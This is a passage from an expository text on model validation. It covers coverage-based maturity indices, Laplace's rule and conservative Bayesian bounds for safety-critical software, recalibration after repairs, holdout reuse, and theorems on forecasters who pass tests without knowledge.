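Here η is coverage and N_K is the number of adjustable parameters. N_R is the usual number for models of the same type, which Hemez and colleagues set at 5. The remaining discrepancy, δ, is the size of the error that calibration cannot remove, relative to the size of the predictions. The index falls as N_K rises because more adjustable parameters make the data easier to fit. Hemez and colleagues intend the maximum to be 1, but a model with fewer than five parameters could score higher.

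For beryllium, they used the Preston–Tonks–Wallace model, which predicts the stress in a metal as it deforms. They mention eight fitted coefficients but list seven and use seven in their scores. They estimated how probable different combinations of coefficient values were, rather than looking for a single best set, and also estimated the remaining error. They started with two tests and repeated the analysis as they added each of the others.

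| Tests used | Coverage | Remaining discrepancy | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 7.1% | 7% |
| 3 | 5% | 7.2% | 10% |
| 4 | 8% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 6 | 34% | 9.7% | 61% |
| 7 | 56% | 11.8% | 72% |
| 8 | 56% | 11.2% | 73% |
| 9 | 63% | 12.0% | 73% |
| 10 | 74% | 16.9% | 71% |

(Two tests cannot enclose an area, so the 3% in the first row must come from some additional convention.)

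The sixth test matters most. The first five all deformed the metal quickly, at rates of 3,000 per second or more, and after them the discrepancy was below 1%. The sixth used a rate of 1 per second, and the discrepancy rose to nearly 10%. Someone who had stopped after five tests would have badly overestimated the model's accuracy at low rates.

The index nevertheless rose from 22% to 61% at this step, because coverage more than tripled. The rise makes sense if maturity means knowing how well a model performs across its range, but not if it means the model performs well. At 74% coverage, this model would still score about 50% if its discrepancy were 50%. Users therefore need to see the discrepancy as well as the index.

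Hemez and colleagues also scored two altered versions of the model. One replaced a mathematical function with a simpler one, and the other left out the way the metal hardens under stress. As they had expected, the original scored best and the version without hardening scored worst. The simpler function lowered the score only slightly. Making the tests more varied by adding the hot ones raised the score much more than restoring the original function did.

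The weights in the formula are a matter of choice. Changing all three by up to 48% can lower the final score from 71% to about 60%. Hemez and colleagues point out that the trend stays the same, but they judged the model acceptable because its scores were above 70%, and that judgement depends on the weights.

Coverage also depends on the scale used. The intended range runs from 0.0001 to about 4,000 per second. Tests at 0.0001 and 2 per second nearly coincide on an ordinary scale, but they are more than half the range apart on the logarithmic scale that Hemez and colleagues use to plot their tests. Both scales are valid, but engineers should choose the one that better reflects how the metal's behaviour changes with speed.

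### When the error stops changing

The scores in the table level off after the seventh test. Hemez and colleagues call this stabilisation and take it to illustrate that a model can reach maturity if testers run enough experiments. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* argues that each new experiment should add less information than the one before, so the estimated error should settle at the model's true error.

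The beryllium scores are weak evidence of this because the formula is almost flat between 56% and 74% coverage. A model with seven parameters and no error would score 76% at 56% coverage and 77% at 74% coverage, so its index would also appear to stabilise. The discrepancy itself rose from 12.0% to 16.9% with the last test, so it had not stabilised.

Even an error that has settled may change in conditions that nobody has tested. For example, when water flows slowly through a smooth pipe one centimetre wide, the flow is smooth, and a simple law predicts that the pressure loss is proportional to the speed. Above about 0.23 metres per second, the flow can become turbulent and the law no longer holds. Suppose testers run 20 tests at speeds up to 0.2 metres per second, and the law is within 2% every time. More tests at these speeds would not change the error. But at 0.4 metres per second, turbulence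 makes the true loss about two and a half times the predicted one.

If engineers intend to use the law at speeds up to 0.4 metres per second, the tests cover half of that range. This is a useful warning, but the PMI would obscure it. With a 2% error and the usual number of parameters for such a law, the PMI would be about 87%, higher than any score the beryllium model received. A rival law that included turbulence would agree with the simple one on all 20 tests.

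A new mechanism can also appear between tested conditions. Suppose a footbridge barely moves when people walk across it at one step per second or at three, but sways strongly at two because that rhythm matches its natural frequency. Tests at one and three steps per second would give 100% coverage of the range, yet a model that left out the swaying would pass both.

*Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* suggests that different assumptions dominate a model's predictions in different parts of its range. If so, testers should try to run at least one test wherever a different assumption might start to matter. For the pipe, this means testing above the speed at which engineers expect turbulence. Stabilisation is good evidence about the kinds of conditions the tests have sampled, but not about whether the testers have missed a kind.

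Spreading tests as widely as possible offers some protection when testers don't know where to look, but it may not be the best way to learn about a model's errors. Egeberg compared two ways of choosing tests for a model of how steel slowly deforms under stress. The first spread the tests out and reached 99% coverage after adding 20 tests to an initial three. The second chose tests that would help improve the estimate of the model's error, and reached only about 80%. But in a separate example where the true error was known, the second method estimated it more accurately. Egeberg also tried combining the two methods, so that some tests explored new conditions and others examined the errors already found.

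## What a run of passed tests says about the next one

Both of Egeberg's methods involve choosing tests for what they might reveal. Engineers who check safety software often instead draw tests at random from the situations that will arise in use. If the software passes all n tests, the engineers can estimate how likely it is to pass the next one.

The failure rate of a program or model, p, is the chance that a randomly chosen use of it ends in failure. A program always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that it is uncertain which inputs cause failures and when those inputs will turn up. The same is true of many scientific models. The airless model of a falling ball always fails on a softball dropped 100 metres, but a tester may not know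 what users will want to drop next.

### Laplace's rule

If each test has a chance p of failure and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester doesn't know p. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable beforehand. Averaged over all these values, the chance of n passes in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 passes is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next test is a pass after n passes:

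chance of another pass = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of passing the next test is 92% after ten straight passes and 99% after 100. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that someone who understood the solar system should be far more confident.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, apply the same formula to methods of developing software. If a company's method has produced eight extremely reliable products out of eight, the formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be as good. They think this figure is probably optimistic, because a new project is seldom as similar to the old ones as the formula assumes.

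### Even odds of lasting as long again

By similar reasoning, the chance of passing m more tests in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m is about as large as n. Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, its chance of surviving a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000.

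This makes extreme reliability hard to demonstrate by testing. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers would have to observe a billion hours without failure before they could give a system a 50% chance of running another billion without one. With a thousand copies running at once, that would take more than a century.

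The even odds depend on treating all failure rates as equally plausible at the start, which gives a lot of weight to very bad systems. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, would raise the chance of lasting as long again to about 71%. Neither choice makes a short test strong evidence of a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe an engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their calculations, the engineer has to start with a 46% probability that the system will last that long, because the successful test raises it only to 50%.

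Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian model that combines disparate evidence*, found that even an excellent record for similar products improves engineers' confidence in a new product only modestly, partly because it is hard to know how similar the products are.

### Bounds on the failure rate

After n passes and no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 passes support a rate below 1 in 100. This is called the rule of three. It holds because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% confidence is also a severity in Mayo's sense, because a system with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once.

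For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 4,603 passed tests, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.01. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that a Bayesian who starts with Laplace's assumption needs 4,602. Its example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown, and the reactor's owner agreed to test the software on 5,000 simulated demands. If the software had failed on one demand, the tester would have needed 6,636 demands in total for the same confidence.

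Bishop and colleagues describe the role of such figures in licensing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement for its main protection software was a failure rate no worse than 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the station had a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the software on other evidence, such as the quality of its development, and extensive random testing later supported the revised figure.

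Even 99% confidence in a bound leaves the system's future performance uncertain. Under Laplace's assumption, software that has passed 4,602 demands has only an 82% chance of passing the next 1,000 without a failure. Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating 99% confidence as certainty, because the bound doesn't limit how bad the system could be in the remaining 1% of cases. If it always failed in those cases, the overall chance of failure on the next demand could be 1.1%, 11 times the 0.1% bound.

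### The least favourable prior

Few engineers believe that all failure rates are equally probable, but few could justify any other complete prior. Bishop and colleagues therefore introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Many priors are consistent with that statement. The method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the tests, so an assessor with any of the other priors can be at least as confident.

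Suppose the assessor with this 90% confidence wants to show that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the system passes 1,000 random tests. Two choices make the conclusion as unfavourable as possible:

- The 90% goes on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. This is the worst rate the statement allows, so it makes the passes as improbable as it can for a good system.
- The other 10% goes just above 1 in 1,000. All of it then counts against the claim, and a system this close to the limit is the kind of bad system most likely to pass.

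At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of 1,000 passes is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.990. At 1 in 1,000, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.368. The passes therefore multiply the odds by 0.990/0.368, or about 2.7, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1. The assessor can then be at least 96% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Guaranteed confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 passes | Passes needed for 99% |
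|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 2,421 |
| 50% | 73% | 4,640 |
| 10% | 23% | 6,858 |

A strong prior roughly halves the 4,603 passes that the tester would otherwise need, and a weak one raises that number by about half. But no number of passes can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, because the assessor has not specified how the 90% probability is spread below that figure.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Bishop and colleagues calculate the highest chance that the next demand will fail when an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. Before any tests, the worst case puts the other 1% on a system that always fails, which makes the chance 1.05%. Ten passes rule out such a system and cut the highest chance to 0.085%. After 1,000 passes it is 0.0504%, and further passes can never bring it below 0.05%. If the expert also gave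 a 50% probability that the software has no faults, 1,000 passes would bring it down to 0.019%.

### Self-driving cars

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the method to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a test and each fatal accident as a failure. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had earlier calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe, which is the figure the rule of three gives.

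Zhao and colleagues suppose that the manufacturer aims to make the cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the manufacturer has succeeded needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The researchers suggest that high initial confidence could come from a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, if that system is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

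The lower mileage requirement comes entirely from the prior. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, which only doubles the odds, and a regulator who did not share the initial belief would have no reason to accept the lower figure. The conservative method also requires many more miles when there are fatalities. With 43 fatalities, showing a rate 20% below that of human drivers would take 6.4 billion miles under Laplace's assumption and 79 billion under the conservative method, even with 90% initial confidence.

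### How much the shape of the prior contributes

Salako and Muhammad (2025) generalise the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and give each a probability, and the tests can include failures. The result is the lowest chance, consistent with those probabilities, that the system will pass the next m demands.

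Salako and Muhammad use this to re-examine the figure of 4,602 demands. Under Laplace's assumption, passing all 4,602 gives a 99% chance of passing the next 46. They keep the probabilities that Laplace's assumption gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, but no longer assume that the probability is spread evenly within each range. The tester then needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 passes to make the same claim, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Most of the apparent strength of 4,602 passes therefore came from assuming an even spread within each range, which few assessors could defend.

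If the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many tests the system passes. This is because the assessor has not ruled out the possibility that every system in the better range never fails and every system in the worse range nearly always does. In that case, a failure shows that the system is in the worse range. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the system is probably very good but not perfect.

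### Doubts about independence

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. In their model, the chance that a test fails can depend on the previous result. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there were ten or ten million.

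Salako and Zhao consider three imaginary assessors who each assign a 5% probability that test results tend to repeat and a 5% probability that they tend to alternate. As passes accumulate, each assessor's guaranteed confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. Any nonzero probability that results tend to repeat is enough to cause the fall, while the possibility that they alternate makes no visible difference.

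Suppose, for example, that the earlier assessor with 90% prior confidence assigns 1 percentage point of the remaining 10% to the possibility that the system is unacceptable but passes every test, because the tests are too easy or the tester cannot recognise a failure. The guaranteed confidence then rises to 95% after 1,000 passes and nearly 99% after 7,000, but falls to 97% after 100,000 and 38% after 500,000. Even a good system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should have failed about five times in 500,000 tests, so the perfect record becomes suspicious, as it did with the faulty timer.

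The fall depends on the assumption that even a good system must fail sometimes. If 9 of the 90 percentage points were assigned to a system with no faults, the guaranteed confidence would never drop below 90%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results that support this. For most testers, though, the practical lesson is to check the tests themselves before adding thousands more. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the pass criterion had become more important limits on confidence.

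### From software to scientific models

The same formulas can apply to a scientific model if its tests are representative, its pass criterion is reliable and conditions stay the same. Each requirement is harder to meet for a scientific model than for reactor software.

To make their tests representative, the reactor's testers randomly chose a type of accident, such as a broken pipe, and then details such as the size and location of the break, in the proportions they expected in use. Scientists usually test a model where they happen to have data. Suppose the airless model passes 300 tests with heavy balls, but a tenth of its future uses will involve softballs dropped from a great height, which it gets wrong. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 1%, when it is really at least 10%. Spreading the tests evenly to increase coverage doesn't make them representative either, because users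 may need the model mainly in one part of its range. Daily weather forecasts come closer to being representative tests, since every forecast is both a use and a test. But bad forecasts may cluster in unusual weather, so 100 days of forecasts provide less evidence than 100 independent tests, and good forecasts in summer are little evidence that winter forecasts will be good.

A reliable pass criterion must show whether each prediction was good enough for its use. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level doesn't do this, since even a correct model fails one test in 20. The test may also miss predictions that are badly wrong. If it catches only one bad prediction in five, 300 passes support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is below 1%. Testers therefore need measurements that are precise compared with the error users can tolerate.

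Conditions may also change after the tests. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict because experience under slightly different conditions is still relevant, though it is hard to say how relevant.

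Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a self-driving car needs when it moves to a new city after driving 69 million miles without a fatality in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs none. With 99% confidence, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality in the new city, and with 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the first city only. A groundwater modeller whose predictions have held for years faces a similar problem when farmers start to pump much more water. The past successes are still evidence, but how strong depends on the modeller's reasons for thinking that the aquifer will respond in the same way.

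## Passing tests after the model has been changed

Modellers often change a model, usually to repair it after a failed test. The changed version is, strictly speaking, a new model, so its users have to decide how much of the old version's test record still counts.

### What a repaired model keeps

Sornette and colleagues faced this question with their model of sunlight in cloudy air. After new measurements contradicted it, other researchers combined it with an older theory of how light spreads through cloud, and the hybrid fitted the data. Sornette and colleagues called the hybrid ad hoc and said that such a significant modification meant going "back to validation step 1". The hybrid's trust score would start again at 1, regardless of the original model's score.

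The rule is cautious, but it can discard good evidence. Sornette and colleagues also say that a model's starting score should reflect the evidence accumulated so far, but they don't explain how large a change to the model must be before that evidence stops counting.

The model of a falling ball without air resistance predicted that a softball would fall 100 metres in 4.5 seconds, but the fall took 5.4. Suppose the modeller adds air resistance and chooses the drag coefficient that gives 5.4 seconds. For a bowling ball falling 60 metres, this changes the prediction only from 3.50 to 3.55 seconds, so the repaired model still fits the earlier timings. Those timings can reasonably still count as evidence for the model, because the modeller did not use them to design the repair. The softball result adds little support, since the modeller chose the coefficient to match it.

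Another modeller might multiply all softball times by 1.2. This fits the same data as well as adding air resistance does, so the data give no reason to prefer either change. A new test could distinguish between them. For a softball falling 50 metres, the version with air resistance predicts 3.5 seconds and the other predicts 3.8.

In a large simulation, one change may affect many predictions, so the modeller has to rerun the earlier tests to find out which ones the model still passes. But a modeller who tries several repairs and keeps the one that does best on those tests has used them to build the model, so passing them is then weaker evidence for it.

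### Tuning without end

Some hydrologists recommend splitting the data in two, calibrating a model on the first part and checking it against the second. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model almost always fits the second part badly at first, so the modeller adjusts it again and the check becomes further calibration.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims at "empirical adequacy", or agreement with what we can observe, rather than truth. Oreskes and colleagues say that a model that constantly needs adjustment has only "forced empirical adequacy". They consider this a poor basis for judging the long-term safety of a waste site. A small error in the inputs may not affect the fit over the years on record but can grow into a large one over much longer periods.

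It is fair to criticise modellers who report only the final fit, but a model's performance just before each adjustment is a real test. Suppose a groundwater model misses new measurements by 5 metres on average before its first adjustment, by 2 metres before the second and by half a metre before the third. The modeller made each set of predictions before seeing the measurements, so the shrinking error is evidence that the model is improving. If the error were 5 metres every time, a good fit after each adjustment would be no reason to trust the next prediction. Modellers who keep tuning a model should therefore publish the errors from before each adjustment.

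### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long debated whether data can support a theory built to fit them. They call this kind of fit accommodation, as opposed to prediction. On one view, only new predictions count. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell stressed the special value of successful predictions but did not dismiss other evidence. John Stuart Mill and later John Maynard Keynes replied that the date of an observation doesn't affect how well it supports a theory.

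The history of general relativity is a problem for the strict version of the first view. Sornette and colleagues count both the 1919 eclipse and an anomaly in Mercury's orbit as critical tests of the theory. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than 50 years when Einstein explained it in 1915. But the theory had no adjustable number that could be set to match the anomaly, so it would be odd to give it no credit.

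A simple calculation suggests that flexibility matters more than timing. Suppose a model has a parameter with ten equally plausible values, and each value predicts a different one of an experiment's ten possible results. The modeller runs the experiment and sets the parameter to match the result. Some value would have matched any result, so the match doesn't change the odds that the model is right, assuming all ten results were equally likely if it is wrong. With the parameter kept at that value, the model then correctly predicts the result of a second experiment, which had a one-in-ten chance if the model is wrong. This multiplies the odds by 10.

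The order makes no difference. The two results together have a probability of 1/10 if the model is right and 1/100 if it is wrong, so they multiply the odds that the model is right by 10, even if both were known before anyone invented it. Calibration data can also provide some support. If the first experiment had 100 equally probable results and the dial could match only ten of them, the match would multiply the odds by 10.

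Outsiders rarely know how many settings a modeller tried or how many equations they discarded. But if a prediction was published before the experiment, outsiders can be sure that the modeller could not have adjusted the model to the result. Such predictions therefore deserve extra weight in practice, even though the date does not matter in itself.

After distinguishing several Bayesian approaches, Frisch (2019) argues in *Calibration, Validation, and Confirmation* that successful predictions test a complex computer simulation more stringently, and confirm it more strongly, than a fit to data used to tune it.

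Calibration can hide a model's errors. If a modeller used bowling-ball drops to calibrate a model that ignores air resistance, the fitted value for gravity would be too low, which would compensate for the missing air resistance. The modeller could notice this error because physicists know the strength of gravity from other experiments. But many parameters in groundwater models have no independently known value, so a modeller may see nothing wrong until the model has to predict something new.

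### Using the same test data again

Even data set aside for testing can lose their value if a modeller uses them repeatedly. Suppose each worthless version of a model has a 20% chance of passing a test, and the modeller tries one version after another until one passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 worthless versions passes is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

| Worthless versions tried | At least one passes, if each has a 20% chance | At least one passes, if each has a 5% chance |
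|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

The modeller was almost certain to end up with a pass, so the pass multiplied the odds by a factor close to 1. A reader who hears only about the version that passed may think the test had 80% power and that the factor was 4.75.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied the harder case in which each result influences what the modeller tries next. They warn that repeatedly using the same test data in this way can easily cause overfitting, meaning that the model fits accidents of that data.

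Suppose the test data show whether it rained on each of 1,000 days, half of them wet, and a modeller has 100 programs that guess at random. The luckiest program will be right on about 54% of the days. But if the modeller sees all the scores, reverses the guesses of every program that scored below half, and then takes a majority vote, the vote will be right on about 60% of the same days. With 500 programs, it will be right on about 71%. On new days it will be right only half the time, because the programs' guesses are unrelated to the weather.

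### Protecting the test data

The simplest remedy is to keep some data from the modeller until the model is finished. A worthless version that passed only through repeated attempts would still have just a 20% chance of passing one new test of the same kind.

If new data are expensive, the tester can instead limit what the modeller learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues show how to do this with differential privacy, a technique first developed to protect personal information. It adds random noise to the test results so that changing any one measurement would barely affect them. The modeller then learns too little about individual measurements to fit the model to their chance variations.

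One procedure for a reusable test set compares how well a model fits the modeller's own data with how well it fits the hidden data. If the two are close, the modeller sees only the fit to their own data. If they differ, the modeller sees the fit to the hidden data with noise added. The procedure can report only a limited number of these differences before the hidden data are used up. In a simple simulated experiment, it worked better than ordinary reuse.

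Dwork and colleagues also show that results stay reliable if a short enough message could describe everything the modeller learns from the test data. Suppose the tester reveals only whether each version passed, and the modeller stops at the first pass. Until then, the modeller learns from the test data only that each version failed. The chance that any of 20 worthless versions passes is therefore at most 20 times the chance for a single version, however the modeller revises the model. To keep the overall chance at or below 5%, the tester needs a test that a worthless version would pass no more than once in 400 attempts.

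*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit many versions and see their scores on a public ranking. It updates an entrant's score only when a new version is clearly better than their previous best.

Later studies of machine learning found less damage from reusing tests than these calculations might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images to match two sets that researchers had reused for years. Image-recognition programs were 3–15 percentage points less accurate on one new set and 11–14 points less on the other. But programs that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images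 rather than reuse. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results are reassuring for large test sets and for people trying to build good models, but less so for a physical model with 32 measurements, where luck can affect the result much more, or for a modeller who only wants to pass.

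### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can sometimes pass tests on new data without knowing anything about the subject, by adjusting each forecast in response to earlier errors. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example in which a tester compares the average forecast chance of rain with the share of days on which it rains, and fails the forecaster if the two differ too much after a certain date.

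The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, the forecast is 100% whenever the average forecast so far is below the share of days with rain, and 0% whenever it is above. If it rains on the first day, the forecasts add up to half a day less than the number of rainy days, so the next forecast is 100%. If it rains again, the gap stays at half a day, and if it doesn't, the forecasts are half a day too high. The gap never grows, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of rainy days, whatever the weather.

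These forecasts would fail a stricter test called calibration, which here does not mean adjusting a model's parameters. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Some real forecasters fail this test. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave probabilities of 65% to good outcomes that happened only 15% of the time.

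A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it rains every second day, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Forecasts of 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one are far more useful, even though they aren't perfectly calibrated.

A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing how often it rains. A fixed forecasting rule can't guarantee this, because it might rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. But Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather. The tester could add more checks, for example by looking separately at even-numbered days or at days after rain. Foster and Vohra's later survey reports that a forecaster can pass even an infinite list of such checks, including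 every one a computer could carry out.

### Why the trick works so widely

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that calibration is one of many tests that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything. The result covers every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and gives a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, at least a 95% chance of passing. Someone who knows nothing can randomize their forecasts so that they also have at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, whatever happens.

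The proof treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather and wins if the forecaster fails. It has three steps:

1. Suppose Nature has to move first and announce the probabilities it will use. The forecaster can simply repeat them. They are now the true probabilities, so the forecaster passes at least 95% of the time.
2. The minimax theorem, a central result of game theory, says that in games of this kind a player who can choose at random loses nothing by moving first.
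3. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does just as well without hearing Nature's announcement, and it works against every possible sequence of weather.

A one-day test shows why the tester is in such a weak position. If the true chance of rain is 50%, a test that failed a forecast of 50% on either outcome would fail a truthful forecaster half the time, so that forecast must pass whether it rains or not. An ignorant forecaster can therefore say 50% and be sure of passing. Over many days, the tester can fail a constant forecast of 50% on a few unlikely sequences, such as unbroken rain. The ignorant forecaster responds by choosing at random among many theories, so that any given sequence would count against only a few of them.

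Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests in which the tester can keep collecting data forever. They also considered a contract that pays an expert for a theory and punishes the expert if the theory later fails. Larger penalties don't solve the problem, because any terms good enough to attract every informed expert are also acceptable to an ignorant one, even one who assumes the data will be the worst possible.

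### What the result assumes

Olszewski and Sandroni make three main assumptions: the test rarely fails a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, it uses only the data and forecasts up to the time of the verdict, and the forecaster knows how the test works. If the tester chooses at random among several tests, the forecaster only needs to know the odds of each being chosen. Testers can avoid the result by giving up one of these assumptions, though doing so usually has drawbacks.

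Testers could ask a forecaster for a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for situations that never arise. For example, the theory would give the chance of rain on Wednesday after a wet Tuesday, even if Tuesday turns out dry. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that no random strategy can be sure of passing. But Foster and Vohra point out that such a test may take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster, even when it can do so in a finite time.

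Another approach is to restrict the theories that experts may propose. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers theories whose users can eventually learn enough from data to make sharp predictions about future frequencies. The expert has to name a date by which this will happen. Under this restriction, an informed expert passes the paper's test, and an ignorant one can't manipulate it.

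The forecaster's strategy may also be too hard to compute. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a quick test that nobody can reliably fool without solving very difficult problems. In their construction, the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors, and the test fails anyone who doesn't give the correct factors a high probability. Most practical tests don't have this protection.

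In model validation, the easiest assumption to drop is that a test must rarely fail a truthful forecaster. Someone who says every day that the chance of rain is 50% might be telling the truth about a very erratic climate, but a user who needs to plan outdoor work can still reject the forecasts as useless. A test that requires predicting tomorrow's temperature to within 6 degrees nine times out of ten would fail a truthful forecaster wherever temperatures are too unpredictable. The theorem doesn't cover such a test, and an ignorant forecaster has no guaranteed way to pass it. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their result also no longer holds if forecasters may never give probabilities close to 50%. Testers who ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, and set a demanding tolerance, are therefore much harder to fool than those who ask only whether its probabilities are correct.

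People can still abuse known performance measures. Foster and Vohra give the example of fund managers whom investors judge by the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with how much they vary. A manager can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a rare but very large loss.

### Comparing rival forecasters

A tester can also compare two forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time, with any desired reliability. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) explain in *On comparison of experts* that this does not hold when the other forecaster's predictions are close to the informed one's, but then the choice between them matters less.

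The test uses the probabilities that the experts gave to what actually happened. Suppose each day is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of rain. One expert can tell which kind of day it is and forecasts accordingly, and the other says 50% every day. When the better-informed expert gave an 80% chance to what happened, the odds in that expert's favour are multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. When that expert gave it only 20%, they are multiplied by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After 30 days, 24 of the first kind and 6 of the second, the odds have been multiplied by 1.6²⁴ × 0.4⁶, or about 320.

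Nobody could have faulted the 50% forecasts on their own, because the chance of rain is 50% every day for someone who can't tell the days apart. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that a single forecaster can escape detection because any lottery over probabilities is equivalent to another set of probabilities, which the forecaster could truthfully announce. A rival who knows how each day's lottery turned out exposes what the forecaster doesn't know.

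The comparison can occasionally favour the wrong expert. Kavaler and Smorodinsky designed a version that has no chance of ranking an expert who knows the true probabilities below the other, but it needs an infinitely long record and is sometimes inconclusive. A more serious limitation is that both experts may be ignorant. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni about tests meant to identify a forecaster who knows the truth. If none of the forecasters knows it, they can still pass such a test with false forecasts, without coordinating and regardless of the data.

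After a modeller repairs a model, testers can score the old and new versions on data that the modeller did not use for the repair. This shows whether the change improved the predictions. To judge whether the new version is good enough to use, testers still have to compare its errors with what its users can tolerate.

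## Validating once compared with validating continually

Some organisations validate a model once, before anyone relies on it. Others keep comparing its predictions with what happens for as long as they use it. Continual validation can catch errors that appear later, but the repeated tests also make a good model more likely to fail one by chance.

### False alarms

A correct model has about a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests at the 5% level, and over a 99% chance of failing at least one of 100. If testers withdrew a model after its first failure and kept testing long enough, they would withdraw almost every correct model.

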